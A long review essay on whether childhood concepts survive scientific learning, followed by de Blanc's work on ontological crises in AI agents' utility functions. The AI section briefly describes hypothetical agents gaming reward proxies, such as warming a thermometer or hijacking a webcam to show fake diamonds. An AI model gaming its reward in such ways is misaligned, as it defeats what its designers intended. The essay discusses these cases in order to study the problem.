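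The disagreement with Vosniadou is partly about how consistent children's ideas are. When diSessa and colleagues (2004) repeated a study by Vosniadou's group of what children mean by "force", they found much less consistency than that group had. The results depend heavily on how researchers word the questions and how strictly they code the answers. Both sides may also be right, but about different subjects. Children hear one official account of the Earth's shape and can build a model around it, whereas they learn about pushing and pulling from thousands of separate experiences.

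### What should remain in an expert

These theorists mostly explained why learning is hard and said less about what happens many years later. Still, their accounts lead to different expectations about a trained physicist, especially when she must judge quickly whether a statement is true.

| Account | The expert's old concept | A quick judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Posner and colleagues | She has rejected it, though she may remember it | It should have little influence |
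| Carey | It has no place in her present theory | It should have no influence unless she has relearned it as history |
| Chi | "Substance" remains as a category, but heat no longer belongs to it | She should treat heat as a process, with possible lapses into everyday talk |
| Vosniadou | She has revised the assumptions that supported it | The old model should not reappear, unless some assumptions survived |
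| diSessa | The pieces remain, in a new organisation | A familiar situation may still trigger the wrong piece |

The first two rows are the clearest cases of replacement. If a physicist took longer to reject a false statement when it fit her childhood ideas, that would count against a strong reading of Posner's and Carey's accounts, on which the old concept has lost all influence. It would not refute their other claims, because the new concept could still be incommensurable with the old one, and she could still prefer it for good reasons.

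Such a delay would not establish that diSessa is right either, because a physicist would be slower whether she had kept a whole childhood theory beside the scientific one or only a few p-prims. To tell which she had kept, researchers would have to see whether her lapses follow a consistent theory across situations or change with the details of the question. Most of the reaction-time experiments that psychologists began to run in the 2000s tested the easier question of whether old ideas still interfere at all.

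## Since the 2000s: evidence that old concepts survive beside new ones

Most adults know that the Earth orbits the Sun, but they take slightly longer to confirm this than to confirm that the Moon orbits the Earth. Since the 2000s, psychologists have found similar delays in many areas of science, even among professional scientists. Many of these psychologists conclude that people keep their childhood concepts after learning the scientific ones, which is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Posner's or Carey's theory. The delays are well established, but this conclusion is less secure because people can be slow to answer for other reasons.

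### Two hundred statements against the clock

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 American undergraduates to judge 200 statements about ten areas of science and mathematics as true or false, as quickly as they could without becoming careless. Half were *agreeing* statements, which have the same answer under a typical childhood theory and the scientific theory, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth" (true under both). The others were *conflicting* statements, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", which is true under the scientific theory but false under the childhood one.

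The statements in both halves followed the same patterns, such as "*x* revolves around *y*", and were about the same length. Each half contained as many true statements as false ones, so a student who tended to press "true" would not do better on either half.

| Area | Agreeing statements: correct | Conflicting statements: correct | Extra time for conflicting statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 600 ms |
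| Germs | 90% | 69% | 256 ms |
| Inheritance | 78% | 70% | 102 ms |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 404 ms |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 518 ms |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 243 ms |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 172 ms |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 151 ms |
| Thermodynamics | 85% | 61% | 560 ms |
| Waves | 81% | 59% | 374 ms |

The students were more accurate and faster on agreeing statements in every area, although the speed differences for inheritance and mechanics were small enough to be due to chance. The delays on the other statements were between 3% and 15% of the average answer time, which was nearly four seconds. When Shtulman and Valcarcel left out the wrong answers, the delay was statistically significant in nine of the ten areas. The title of the journal version, *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012), is their conclusion. According to Scientific American,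 they tested 150 students for that version.

A delay in answering the question about the Earth is evidence that the childhood concept survives. If a student still has both the childhood theory and the scientific one, they give the same answer about the Moon, but for "The Earth revolves around the sun" one gives "true" and the other "false". She has to settle on an answer before she can press a key, which takes time, and she sometimes picks the wrong one. To answer correctly, she must hold back the childhood answer, which psychologists call *inhibition*. If learning the scientific theory had erased the childhood one, she would have only one theory to consult for either question and should answer both equally fast.

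The argument assumes that the students have learned the science and that the two kinds of statement are equally hard in every other way. The first assumption is doubtful for some areas. The students did no better than chance on conflicting statements about mechanics and evolution, so many of them may have had only the childhood theory. If so, their answers aren't evidence of what happens to that theory after people learn a better one.

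Shtulman and Valcarcel reply that students who simply relied on childhood theories should have shown little delay. They divide the ten areas into five that people usually come to understand before age ten (the first five in the table) and five that they learn later, if at all. They report a longer delay in the late areas (507 milliseconds) than in the early ones (375). But the figures they list for each area average about 376 milliseconds for the early areas and 300 for the late ones. A shorter delay in the late areas is what we would expect if some students had never changed their minds.

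### Professors, physical scientists and patients

Studies of experts avoid this problem, because biology professors clearly know that plants are alive. Young children often say that plants aren't alive, because they associate life with moving by oneself. In *Developmental "Roots" in Mature Biological Knowledge* (2009), Goldberg and Thompson-Schill asked adults to classify things as living or non-living as fast as possible. Undergraduates sometimes classified plants as not alive, and rivers and airplanes as alive. Biology professors at Yale were also slower and less accurate with plants than with animals, according to Shtulman and Valcarcel's account of the study.

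Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) tested a different childhood habit, explaining natural things by their purpose. They asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations such as "the earth has an ozone layer to protect it from UV light". Under time pressure, the scientists were inclined to accept them, although there is no reason in physics to think the ozone layer has a purpose. Kelemen and Rosset had found the same tendency in undergraduates in 2009.

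Shtulman and Young (2024) point out in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* that these experts may not have been experts on the questions they were asked. A biologist who studies reactions inside cells may think no more often than anyone else about whether plants are alive, and a string theorist has little reason to think about ozone. This weakens the claim that even a lifetime of practice can't remove an old idea, but not the more modest claim that someone can know the right answer and still be slow to give it.

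The delay also lasts into old age. *Tensions between science and intuition across the lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016) compared 104 younger adults (average age about 20) with 48 older adults (average age about 65). The older group was just as accurate, but conflicting statements slowed them down more. Older people are slower at most tasks, so part of the larger delay may be unrelated to childhood theories.

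*How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* (Young and Shtulman, 2020) describes a study by Zaitchik and Solomon (2008) in which patients with Alzheimer's disease made the same mistakes as young children about what is alive, even when they had plenty of time, and explicitly defined life by motion. Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik (2007) found that Alzheimer's patients accepted explanations such as "trees exist so that plants and animals have shade", which healthy people of the same age rejected.

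The patients' definitions are especially informative because a patient who defines life by motion has come up with the childhood idea herself. A true-or-false test has only two answers, so every mistake on a conflicting statement matches the childhood theory, and a student who guesses will seem to follow that theory half the time.

It is less clear why she thinks of it. Shtulman and Young believe the disease takes away the ability to inhibit the old theory. The disease may instead have destroyed her knowledge of biology, leaving nothing for the old theory to compete with. Either way, something like the child's concept has outlasted the adult's, unless she worked it out again by noticing that animals move and stones don't.

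### Other reasons for a slow answer

Potvin, Chastenay and colleagues (2023), in *An understanding of falling bodies across schooling and experience*, accept a delay as evidence of interference only if the two kinds of question are equally complex and nothing else could plausibly have caused it. Matching the wording doesn't guarantee this. One of Shtulman and Valcarcel's statements that agrees with a childhood theory of fractions is "12/13 is greater than 1/13", and one that conflicts with it is "1/13 is greater than 1/30". The first two fractions differ by about 0.85 and the other two by about 0.04, and people compare quantities faster when they are far apart. If the other fraction statements were similar, part of the delay for fractions, the longest in the experiment, came from this difference in the gaps and not from the childhood theory.

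Some of the scoring is also questionable. Shtulman and Valcarcel count "Fire is composed of matter" as false. But a flame is largely hot gas and glowing soot, both of which are matter, so a student who knew more chemistry might hesitate or give the answer scored as wrong.

A more general problem is that some examples of a concept are more typical than others. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is, but this doesn't show that they once had a concept of birds that excluded penguins. Similarly, an adult who has only the scientific concepts may see a cactus as an unusual living thing and a bubble as an unusual material object. This could also explain the delays on false statements. A river resembles living things because it moves, so people should take longer to judge that it isn't alive than to judge that a hammer isn't.

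Researchers could test this explanation with living things that are unusual but clearly move by themselves, such as jellyfish. If adults classified jellyfish as quickly as they classified dogs but were slow to classify grass, which is ordinary, the child's idea of life would be the better explanation.

Even if something from childhood does slow people down, it may be an association between words rather than a concept. Stern, Delaval and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit associations of teleology and essentialism concepts with genetics concepts*, looked for such associations in 169 secondary-school students with an *implicit association test*. In the standard version, people sort words by pressing one of two keys. Flowers and good words first share a key, and later flowers share a key with bad words instead. The score is

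*D* = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) / *s*,

where *t*₁ is the average time with the expected pairing, *t*₂ is the average time with the unexpected one, and *s* is the standard deviation of all these times. A positive score suggests that the person associates flowers with good things.

Stern and colleagues used words about genetics and the environment in place of flowers and insects. Students moderately associated genetics with goals rather than chance, and with stability rather than change. But a student can get a positive score without believing that genes have goals, perhaps because she has often heard people talk about "the gene for" something. Similarly, an adult might hesitate over "Coats produce heat", another of Shtulman and Valcarcel's statements, because she associates coats with warmth, even if she has no theory that coats generate it.

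Unlike an association, a concept lets people draw conclusions. Someone who had kept a child's concept of life would tend to be wrong about the same things in questions about breathing, feeding and reproduction. An average delay across many statements doesn't reveal such a pattern, so these experiments leave open whether adults keep whole childhood theories or only diSessa's p-prims.

Adults may not store the old idea at all. Bryce and Blown (2023), in *Ausubel's meaningful learning re-visited*, review research suggesting that people reconstruct what they remember instead of retrieving fixed representations. They think it is useful to regard concepts as skills, although they also believe that early ideas coexist with scientific ones. On this view, an adult need not have kept her childhood belief that the Sun moves around the Earth. The idea may occur to her again whenever somebody asks, because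 she can see the Sun cross the sky.

Some errors do seem to come from perception or short-term memory. Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* describes an experiment in which people saw moving objects vanish and had to recall where each was last visible. They typically remembered an object as further along its path than it had been. The path they imagined was closer to impetus physics, the view that a moving object carries its push along with it, than to Newton's laws. People might make this error whether or not they had ever held a theory of motion.

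The scientists in Kelemen's study must also have worked out at least some of their answers on the spot. One of the explanations was that moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion, and few physicists can have had an opinion about this as children. They probably still had a general habit from childhood of looking for purposes, and formed a new belief by applying it to the moss.

### Physicists in a brain scanner

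In *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of 25 people with doctorates in physics, most of them university professors, as they judged 64 statements about physics and 64 about biology. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which indicate how active each area of the brain is. Some statements agreed with childhood ideas and others conflicted with them. Children may think that only hot things contain thermal energy, so "a campfire contains thermal energy" agrees with the childhood idea and "an ice cube contains thermal energy" conflicts with it. The two kinds of statement were almost the same length in total, with 566 words in the agreeing ones and 568 in the conflicting ones.

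| | Agreeing statements | Conflicting statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics: correct | 96.3% | 80.6% | 15.7 points |
| Physics: time | 3.54 s | 4.18 s | 0.64 s |
| Biology: correct | 89.6% | 76.4% | 13.2 points |
| Biology: time | 3.18 s | 3.46 s | 0.27 s |

These are large differences for people answering questions that a typical 12-year-old could read. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues report effect sizes of 2.1 standard deviations for the delay in physics and 0.9 for the one in biology. But their stated formula, which divides the difference between the averages by the spread among people, gives only about 0.8 and 0.4. The larger figures seem to reflect how consistently the physicists slowed down.

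The physicists slowed down more than twice as much in physics as in biology. If training weakened childhood ideas, we might expect them to slow down less in physics. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues suggest that the physicists reasoned more deeply about physics, but caution that the study didn't match the physics statements with the biology ones. If deeper reasoning caused the extra delay, that delay doesn't measure how long physicists need to suppress an old idea.

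In the scans, several areas at the front of the brain were more active during conflicting statements. These areas included parts of the inferior and middle frontal gyri, which are also active when people stop themselves from giving an impulsive response. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues therefore think that the physicists were inhibiting childhood ideas.

This is a *reverse inference*, from activity in a brain area to the mental process that caused it. Such inferences are risky because most areas take part in many processes. The middle frontal gyrus, for instance, is also active when people hold information in mind or switch between tasks, and they might do either just because a question is difficult. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend considerable caution. They also used a fairly lenient statistical threshold, so they can't say exactly where within an active area the effect occurred.

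There are two further reasons for doubt. First, the researchers analysed brain activity over blocks of four statements, so they included wrong answers. The physicists got about a fifth of the conflicting physics statements wrong, and on those they presumably failed to inhibit anything. Second, the researchers had predicted more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps detect conflicts and errors, but they found it for biology and not for physics. They suggest that the physicists felt surer about physics, which is plausible, but they had not predicted it.

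Earlier studies had compared experts with beginners. Masson and colleagues (2014) showed diagrams of simple electric circuits to physics students and to humanities students who had never studied physics, and found more frontal activity in the physics students. Difficulty alone is a less plausible explanation here, since the physics students should have found the diagrams easier. But the physics students may have checked the whole circuit, while beginners with a simple, wrong idea of electricity may have answered without much thought.

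The scans are good evidence that experts do extra mental work on conflicting statements, as the response times had already suggested. It is a reasonable guess that this work is inhibition, but the scans can't show that the brain stores a childhood concept. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that some naive ideas "probably never disappear".

### Learning as a change in which idea wins

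Patrice Potvin, who worked on the scanner study, has an account of learning that doesn't depend on any particular brain mechanism. He thinks people usually have several conceptions of the same thing, and that learning changes which one prevails in a given situation. A person's *adherence* to a conception is how useful it seems to her in that situation, compared with the alternatives. The conception with the highest adherence is the *prevalent* one, but the others can still cause *interference*, which makes her slower to reach the right answer.

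This *prevalence* account is compatible with inhibition but doesn't require it. The scientific idea might prevail because the person suppresses competing ideas, or because practice has made it stronger. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues mention both possibilities and say that their results can't distinguish between them.

Potvin and colleagues gave 953 people, from young schoolchildren to university physics teachers, an online task about falling objects. Each of the 60 trials showed two objects held at the top of a tall building, on either Earth or the Moon, and participants predicted which would land first. On the Moon, which has no air, the objects land together. On Earth, the heavier of two balls of the same size lands first because the same air resistance slows it less.

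With more education, people relied less on the idea, common in young children, that heavier things always fall faster (a correlation of −0.32), and more on the idea that all objects land together, even on Earth (a correlation of 0.37). This second idea overextends what Galileo said about falling without air resistance. Secondary-school and college physics teachers believed it so strongly that they did little better on the Earth problems than the 33% expected from guessing. University teachers did much better, though the study included only nine of them.

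This result doesn't fit the simple view that a scientific concept either replaces a childhood one or stays beside it. Many people gave up a childhood idea that works fairly well in air and learned one in physics lessons that works only in a vacuum. The result also suggests that concepts learned in school can interfere with correct answers, as childhood concepts do. The idea that everything lands together seemed to slow correct answers by more than 300 milliseconds in people who had taken their first physics course, and by more than 500 in university teachers.

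However, the interference scores are hard to interpret. In every group except the youngest, the score for "heavier things fall faster" was negative, meaning people responded faster when the right answer contradicted this idea. It would be odd if having a wrong idea made people quicker to reject it.

A simpler explanation is that the two scores partly measure the same difference in opposite directions. Suppose the balls are the same size but one is heavier. On the Moon, the right answer contradicts "heavier things fall faster" and agrees with "everything lands together", while on Earth it's the other way round. If people take longer over the Earth problem, this will count as interference from one idea and negative interference from the other. But they might take longer only because they have to think about air resistance. Potvin and colleagues require the questions to be equally complex, which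 is therefore hard to achieve in their task.

### Whether teaching removes the delay

Young and Shtulman gave 142 children aged 5 to 12 a true-or-false test about life and matter. The children were 18.5 percentage points more accurate on statements where intuition and science agree than on statements where they conflict. Halfway through the test, each child had a lesson of about seven minutes on one of the two subjects, which corrected common mistakes such as thinking that air isn't matter. Accuracy on the conflicting statements rose by 9.4 percentage points for the subject taught but didn't improve for the other.

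The researchers also gave the children brain-teasers with a tempting wrong answer, such as "What do cows drink?" Children who did well on these were more accurate before the lesson and learned more from it, even after the researchers took age into account. Young and Shtulman think the habit of questioning one's first thought helps children choose the scientific answer. But children who had learned little science would also do badly on conflicting statements, so the gap in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the children had two competing ideas.

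Shtulman and Young then looked at whether context or teaching could remove the conflict in adults. They reasoned that students who stopped thinking of the intuitive answer would become faster and more accurate, while students who still thought of it but got better at rejecting it would become more accurate but not necessarily faster.

In one experiment, 100 undergraduates judged 480 statements about life and matter. Between statements, one group saw scientific pictures for two seconds each, another saw everyday pictures, and a control group saw none. Before statements about weight, for example, the scientific pictures were force diagrams like those in a physics textbook, and the everyday ones showed things like dumbbells. Students who saw the scientific pictures were more accurate on conflicting statements than those who saw the everyday ones, but no faster. In the other experiment, 138 undergraduates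 had a lesson that explained the science and corrected common misconceptions, and afterward they were more accurate on conflicting statements but no faster.

These experiments support the prevalence account, because they changed how often students answered with the scientific idea without removing the delay. They are also compatible with the explanation based on typical examples. After a lesson, a student may know that a bubble has weight, but a bubble is still an unusual example of something with weight.

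Shtulman and Young conclude that the conflict "cannot be eliminated altogether", but a single lesson can't establish that, because people often become accurate at something long before they become fast. To find out whether the delay ever disappears, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, preferably in a subject they use every day.

### Colds, COVID-19 and three forms of coexistence

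People can also have two explanations for the same thing when they aren't in a hurry. For *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission* (2022), Labotka and Gelman asked 238 American adults in June and July 2020 how people catch, spread and recover from a viral illness. Half answered about COVID-19 and half about the common cold. Of those who explained illness by the movement of germs, 40% also gave a folk explanation or remedy, such as cold weather or special foods. Of those who gave a folk explanation, 71% also mentioned the movement of germs.

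Labotka and Gelman use three terms from earlier research on beliefs about AIDS in South Africa, where some people blamed both a virus and witchcraft.

- In *target-dependent* thinking, people use different explanations for different questions. One participant said that people catch colds from chilly weather, but explained that keeping one's distance works because it reduces the chance of getting the germ.
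- In *synthetic* thinking, people put two explanations side by side without saying how they are related. One participant thought that colds come from changes in the weather and from being around others who have one. Vosniadou's synthetic models are different, because each is a single picture.
- In *integrative* thinking, people combine the explanations into one account. For example, some participants said that foods rich in vitamin C strengthen the immune system, which then fights the virus.

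Labotka and Gelman found all three in their participants' answers, but they didn't count how common each was.

The inhibition account doesn't easily explain these answers. A participant who says that colds come from both germs and the weather isn't suppressing either idea, and she may see no conflict between them, since an illness can have more than one cause. If so, learning about germs was closer to an ontology addition. In the integrative case, a participant may have only one theory, a theory of the immune system that includes a doubtful belief about vitamins.

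About 66% of the people who answered about colds gave at least one folk explanation, compared with 19% for COVID-19. Labotka and Gelman conclude that familiarity with an illness doesn't make folk theories disappear. The difference may also reflect how new COVID-19 was, since people had had only a few months to develop folk remedies and were hearing about the virus every day. The survey also doesn't show which explanation a person learned first. Many people hear about germs and about dressing warmly at the same age, possibly from the same parent, so the folk theory isn't always the older one.

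### Retention, recoverability and use

The experiments give their best evidence on whether people still use old concepts. Physicists and biologists answer more slowly and less accurately when the right answer contradicts a common childhood idea, and item difficulty is unlikely to explain this in every area. In most of these experiments, however, the answer only determines which key a participant presses. Labotka and Gelman's survey offers some evidence about more important behaviour. People who gave more folk explanations of COVID-19 reported taking fewer precautions (a correlation of −0.28). Folk theories may have made them less careful, but people who distrusted medical advice may also have been more likely both to believe in folk remedies and to skip precautions.

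The evidence for retention is weaker, because a delay could come from a stored theory, a word association or a general habit of looking for purposes. People probably keep something from before they learned the science, but the experiments don't show that they keep the whole childhood concept.

Whether adults can reconstruct a lost concept affects how we should interpret these results, though the experiments were not designed to test it. Adults can define several childhood concepts using adult ones. A young child counts as alive roughly whatever moves by itself, and as matter roughly whatever people can see or touch. A biologist who had lost the child's concept of life could therefore reconstruct it in a moment, and her delay might look the same as if she had kept it.

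The seventeenth-century Florentines' concept of heat would make a better test, because it is harder for modern physicists to rebuild from their own concepts. If physicists under time pressure made a whole set of the mistakes it leads to, such as expecting melting ice to get warmer, that would be better evidence that the old concept itself had survived.

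## 2011 and 2012: what happens to an agent's goals when its ontology changes

If an agent's goals depend on an old concept and the agent drops that concept, it may no longer be able to tell which outcomes it prefers. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* and proposed a way to resolve it.

He assumed that an agent's goal takes the form of a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. In symbols, *U*: *O*₀ → ℝ, where *O*₀ is the set of states in the agent's model. If the agent switches to a model with a different set of states, *O*₁, *U* has no value for any of them. The agent can still predict what its actions will lead to, but it can't rank the results.

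In his example, an agent that switches from atoms to quantum mechanics has the goal of keeping part of a room at a certain temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so a programmer can define the goal by their motion. After the switch, the agent may predict thermometer readings better than before, but *U* still takes the motion of atoms as its input.

A programmer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses, because the possible sensor readings stay the same when the agent's theory of the world changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, works this way and always tries to maximise the numbers that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc rejected this option because people who build agents want to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. An agent rewarded for a reading of 20 °C could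 leave the room cold and warm the thermometer. *Ontology identification*, an article on the same problem, gives a similar example in which an agent whose goal is to see diamonds through its webcam could build something that takes over the webcam and feeds it pictures of diamonds.

### Translating the goal

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action *x*, a matrix *Tˣ* gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, *A*, gives the probability of each reading in each state. The old and new models have different states but the same actions and readings, which the agent can use to compare the models.

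The agent needs a map φ from the new states to the old ones. It runs in this direction because *U* takes old states as its input. The map is *stochastic*, meaning that it can spread one new state over several old ones, with probabilities that add up to 1. The utility of a new state *s* is then the average

*U*₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*t*, *s*) *U*(*t*),

where the sum is over all old states *t*, and φ(*t*, *s*) is the probability that *s* translates to *t*.

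Many maps are possible, so de Blanc required the map to depend on the structure of the two models and not on the labels of their states. If the models are identical apart from labels, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, it should nearly do so.

To meet these requirements, he looked for maps that let each model simulate the other. He introduced a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, though it may not be an exact inverse of φ. To simulate the new model with the old one, the agent translates a new state with φ, predicts the effect of an action in the old model, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, so φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ should be close to *T*₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction. The models should also predict similar readings, so *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁, and *A*₁φ⁻¹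 close to *A*₀.

De Blanc measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*),

which is zero if the distributions *p* and *q* are the same and infinite if *q* rules out something that *p* allows. His method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁‖*A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ‖φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀‖*A*₁φ⁻¹),

where *D* of two matrices means the sum over their columns. (The printed formula has an extra factor in each of the two terms with *A*, but the matrices are the wrong sizes for that, and de Blanc's description matches the version here.)

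### A corridor with one more location than expected

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so *U* is 1 there and 0 elsewhere.

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc thought it should obviously still go to the right end. He could just about imagine an argument for stopping one step short, because the corridor is longer than the agent had believed.

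He searched for φ by hill climbing, a procedure that starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. It found several different solutions. This was the best φ after ten runs:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

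Each column shows how one new location translates into the old ones. The new ends translate to the old ends, and the new middle location is split about evenly between the two old inner ones. Only Old 4 had any utility, so the new utilities match the bottom row, which is 1 for the right end and 0 elsewhere.

The right end keeps its utility because, in each model, the agent's sensors detect it from only one location. If φ translated New 5 to anything other than Old 4, the old model would predict the wrong reading there, and the term *D*(*A*₁‖*A*₀φ) would grow. For New 5 this term contributes −ln φ(Old 4, New 5), which is zero if the probability is 1 and infinite if it is 0. Stopping one step short would be the right plan only if New 4 translated to Old 4. The old model would then predict that the agent sees the right end from New 4, where it sees neither end, so the penalty would again be infinite.

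The simulation is much less accurate inside the corridor. If the agent moves right from New 2, the new model predicts that it will be at New 3. With de Blanc's best maps, going through the old model gives New 3 a probability of only 28% and New 4 a probability of about 72%.

Translating an old state into the new model and back roughly restores it. Old 2, for example, comes back as Old 2 with a probability of 85%. De Blanc claimed that the round trip nearly restores the original information for both old and new states, but New 3 comes back as itself only 28% of the time. So the old concepts are mostly recoverable from the new ones, while the new middle location has no counterpart in the old model.

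The corridor is also an easy case, because the sensors mark the one place the agent cares about, so any sensible translation should find it. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, criticizes writers on this subject for usually choosing examples in which it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis.

### Limits of the method

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He left open how to handle continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors are replaced. The last gap matters a lot because the shared readings protected the goal in the corridor. He also questioned his decision to separate uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about the world's state within a model. An alternative would be to give the agent one model with utilities for only some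 of its states and have it generalise to the rest.

In a LessWrong discussion titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought it was premature to look for specific algorithms when so many philosophical problems were unsolved. Another asked why de Blanc had used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if *p* and *q* swap places. The paper doesn't explain this choice, though it affects the result. A measure without infinite penalties might have allowed a small error at the right end in exchange for a better simulation elsewhere.

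Colthurst (2013) objected that the translated utility function may not be the one the agent wants. Suppose an agent believes there are ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and prefers higher numbers, so that *U*(*x*) = *x*. It then learns that there are a hundred positions, with each old one covering ten of the new. If φ sends every new position to the old one that contains it, the translated utility is a step function. The agent gets 9 at position 90 and also at position 99, so it has no reason to move from 90 to 99. Colthurst would prefer a smooth function such as *x*/10.

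A commenter replied that φ is stochastic, so the utility needn't jump. The corridor example supports this. If the agent wanted to be as far right as possible and valued the old locations at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new ones would get values of 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4. But de Blanc's criterion doesn't require a smooth utility, so whether the utility jumps depends on which φ the search finds.

Colthurst himself proposes choosing among utility functions by *meta-preferences*, preferences about what one's goals should be like. These might favour functions that are smooth, symmetrical or simple. He also requires that the new utilities within each old state average out to the old utility. His example *x*/10 is too high by 0.45 everywhere, but subtracting 0.45 fixes this without affecting any choice. It is harder to say where the meta-preferences come from. Colthurst imagines a robot that is cautious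 about gambling with one resource and then discovers another. Nothing predetermines how cautious it should be with the new resource, so its designers have to decide.

### The same corridor as an addition

De Blanc's agent replaces its model and translates its goal. It could instead treat the discovery as an ontology addition, using the five-location model to predict outcomes and keeping the four-location model to evaluate them. De Blanc didn't work through this version, but his corridor example is simple enough that one could. The agent would leave *U* unchanged and would not have to search for φ, which takes too much computation for large ontologies.

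The two models still need a link, because *U* can't evaluate New 5 directly. The agent could link them through the actions and readings, which both models share. Suppose the agent is at the left end and considers moving right four times. The new model predicts that the agent will then see the right end. In the old model, only Old 4 gives that reading, so the agent gives the plan a value of 1 and carries it out. In this example, adding the new model works without any translation between the two.

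Suppose the agent considers moving right only three times. In the old model, this takes it to Old 4, which has utility 1. In the new model, it ends up at New 4 and sees neither end, which is impossible after three moves in the old model. The agent has to evaluate the plan by the reading rather than by its moves, because otherwise it will stop one step short of the right end and count this as success.

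That works only for goals the sensors can detect. Suppose the goal had been to stand at Old 3, perhaps because there is a wall socket there. Old 3 is two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and no location in the new corridor is both. The sensor readings are the same at all three inner locations, so they can't show which one is Old 3. An agent that counted its steps in the old model would identify New 3 as Old 3, worth 1, if it had come from the left, and as Old 2, worth 0, if it had come from the right.

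De Blanc's φ avoids this inconsistency by giving New 4 a utility of 1 and New 3 about a half. In effect, this treats Old 3 as meaning "next to the right end". If the socket is actually two steps from the left end, the agent will consistently stand in the wrong place, and it could not learn where the socket is by comparing the two models.

The agent could also keep its old model and use φ to link it to the new one. It would then make the same choices as de Blanc's agent, because he defines the new utility by averaging *U* over φ. Keeping the old model could matter later, if the agent discovered a sixth location. It could then map the six locations directly to the original four, whereas an agent that kept only its translated goal would have to translate that goal again, and errors could build up.

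*Science-informed normativity* (2022) argues that a theory of how values should change needs some limits on what counts as a reasonable translation of old values into a new ontology. Without them, an agent could simply pretend to have its old ontology and act on its old values. For example, someone could stop believing that "soul" is a meaningful concept and still claim to value people's souls.

Keeping the old ontology for prediction as well would be worse. *Ontology identification* imagines an agent that wants as much diamond as possible and can consider only universes made of classical atoms. It defines diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It then tries to make diamond in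 the universe outside that computer. Its utility function stays defined, but the agent no longer tries to make the diamonds its designers had in mind.

According to the same article, a more realistic agent would have a map with several levels. It would think about wings when working on aerodynamics, atoms when doing chemistry, and nuclei when doing nuclear engineering. This is an ontology addition on a large scale. The article lists combining probabilities across these levels as an open problem, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

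### How people may avoid the crisis

Wei Dai suggested on LessWrong in December 2012 that people already live with an arrangement like this. He contrasted them with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot models the world as everyday objects, and its goal refers to those objects. When a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, the robot's utility function no longer gets the kind of input it was built for, and its program crashes.

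People also learn that the world consists of particles, but few stop collecting coins. Dai thought this was because they keep their old ontology and values, and add rules for using physics in limited circumstances. Their everyday model treats oneself, other people and inanimate matter as basic. In that model, pain is something a person simply has, so people can comfort a friend without working out which movements of particles amount to pain. A radiographer can use physics to choose an X-ray dose and still rely on the everyday concept when she asks whether the patient is in pain.

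Dai offered this as an impression, not a finding. It fits later laboratory evidence that adults' childhood ideas can still affect their judgements, but those experiments mostly asked people what is true rather than what they value. He also thought the arrangement would fail if minds could be copied or merged. A commenter gave the example of someone who wants everybody's views to count equally in a vote. If one voter makes a thousand copies of herself, it isn't clear whether she should get one vote or a thousand and one. Until now, one person has always meant one body and one separate mind, just as Old 3 was both two steps from one end and one step from the other.

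Another commenter thought there was no gap to bridge, because the world already produces a person's mental picture of it, and that picture produces her value judgements. Joining the two processes would therefore give a judgement about the world itself. This is de Blanc's construction with perception as φ. Dai replied that the process would have to accept every possible state of the world as input, and he couldn't see what process would do that. His objection is strongest for minds unlike any that people have met, which are also the cases that worried him.

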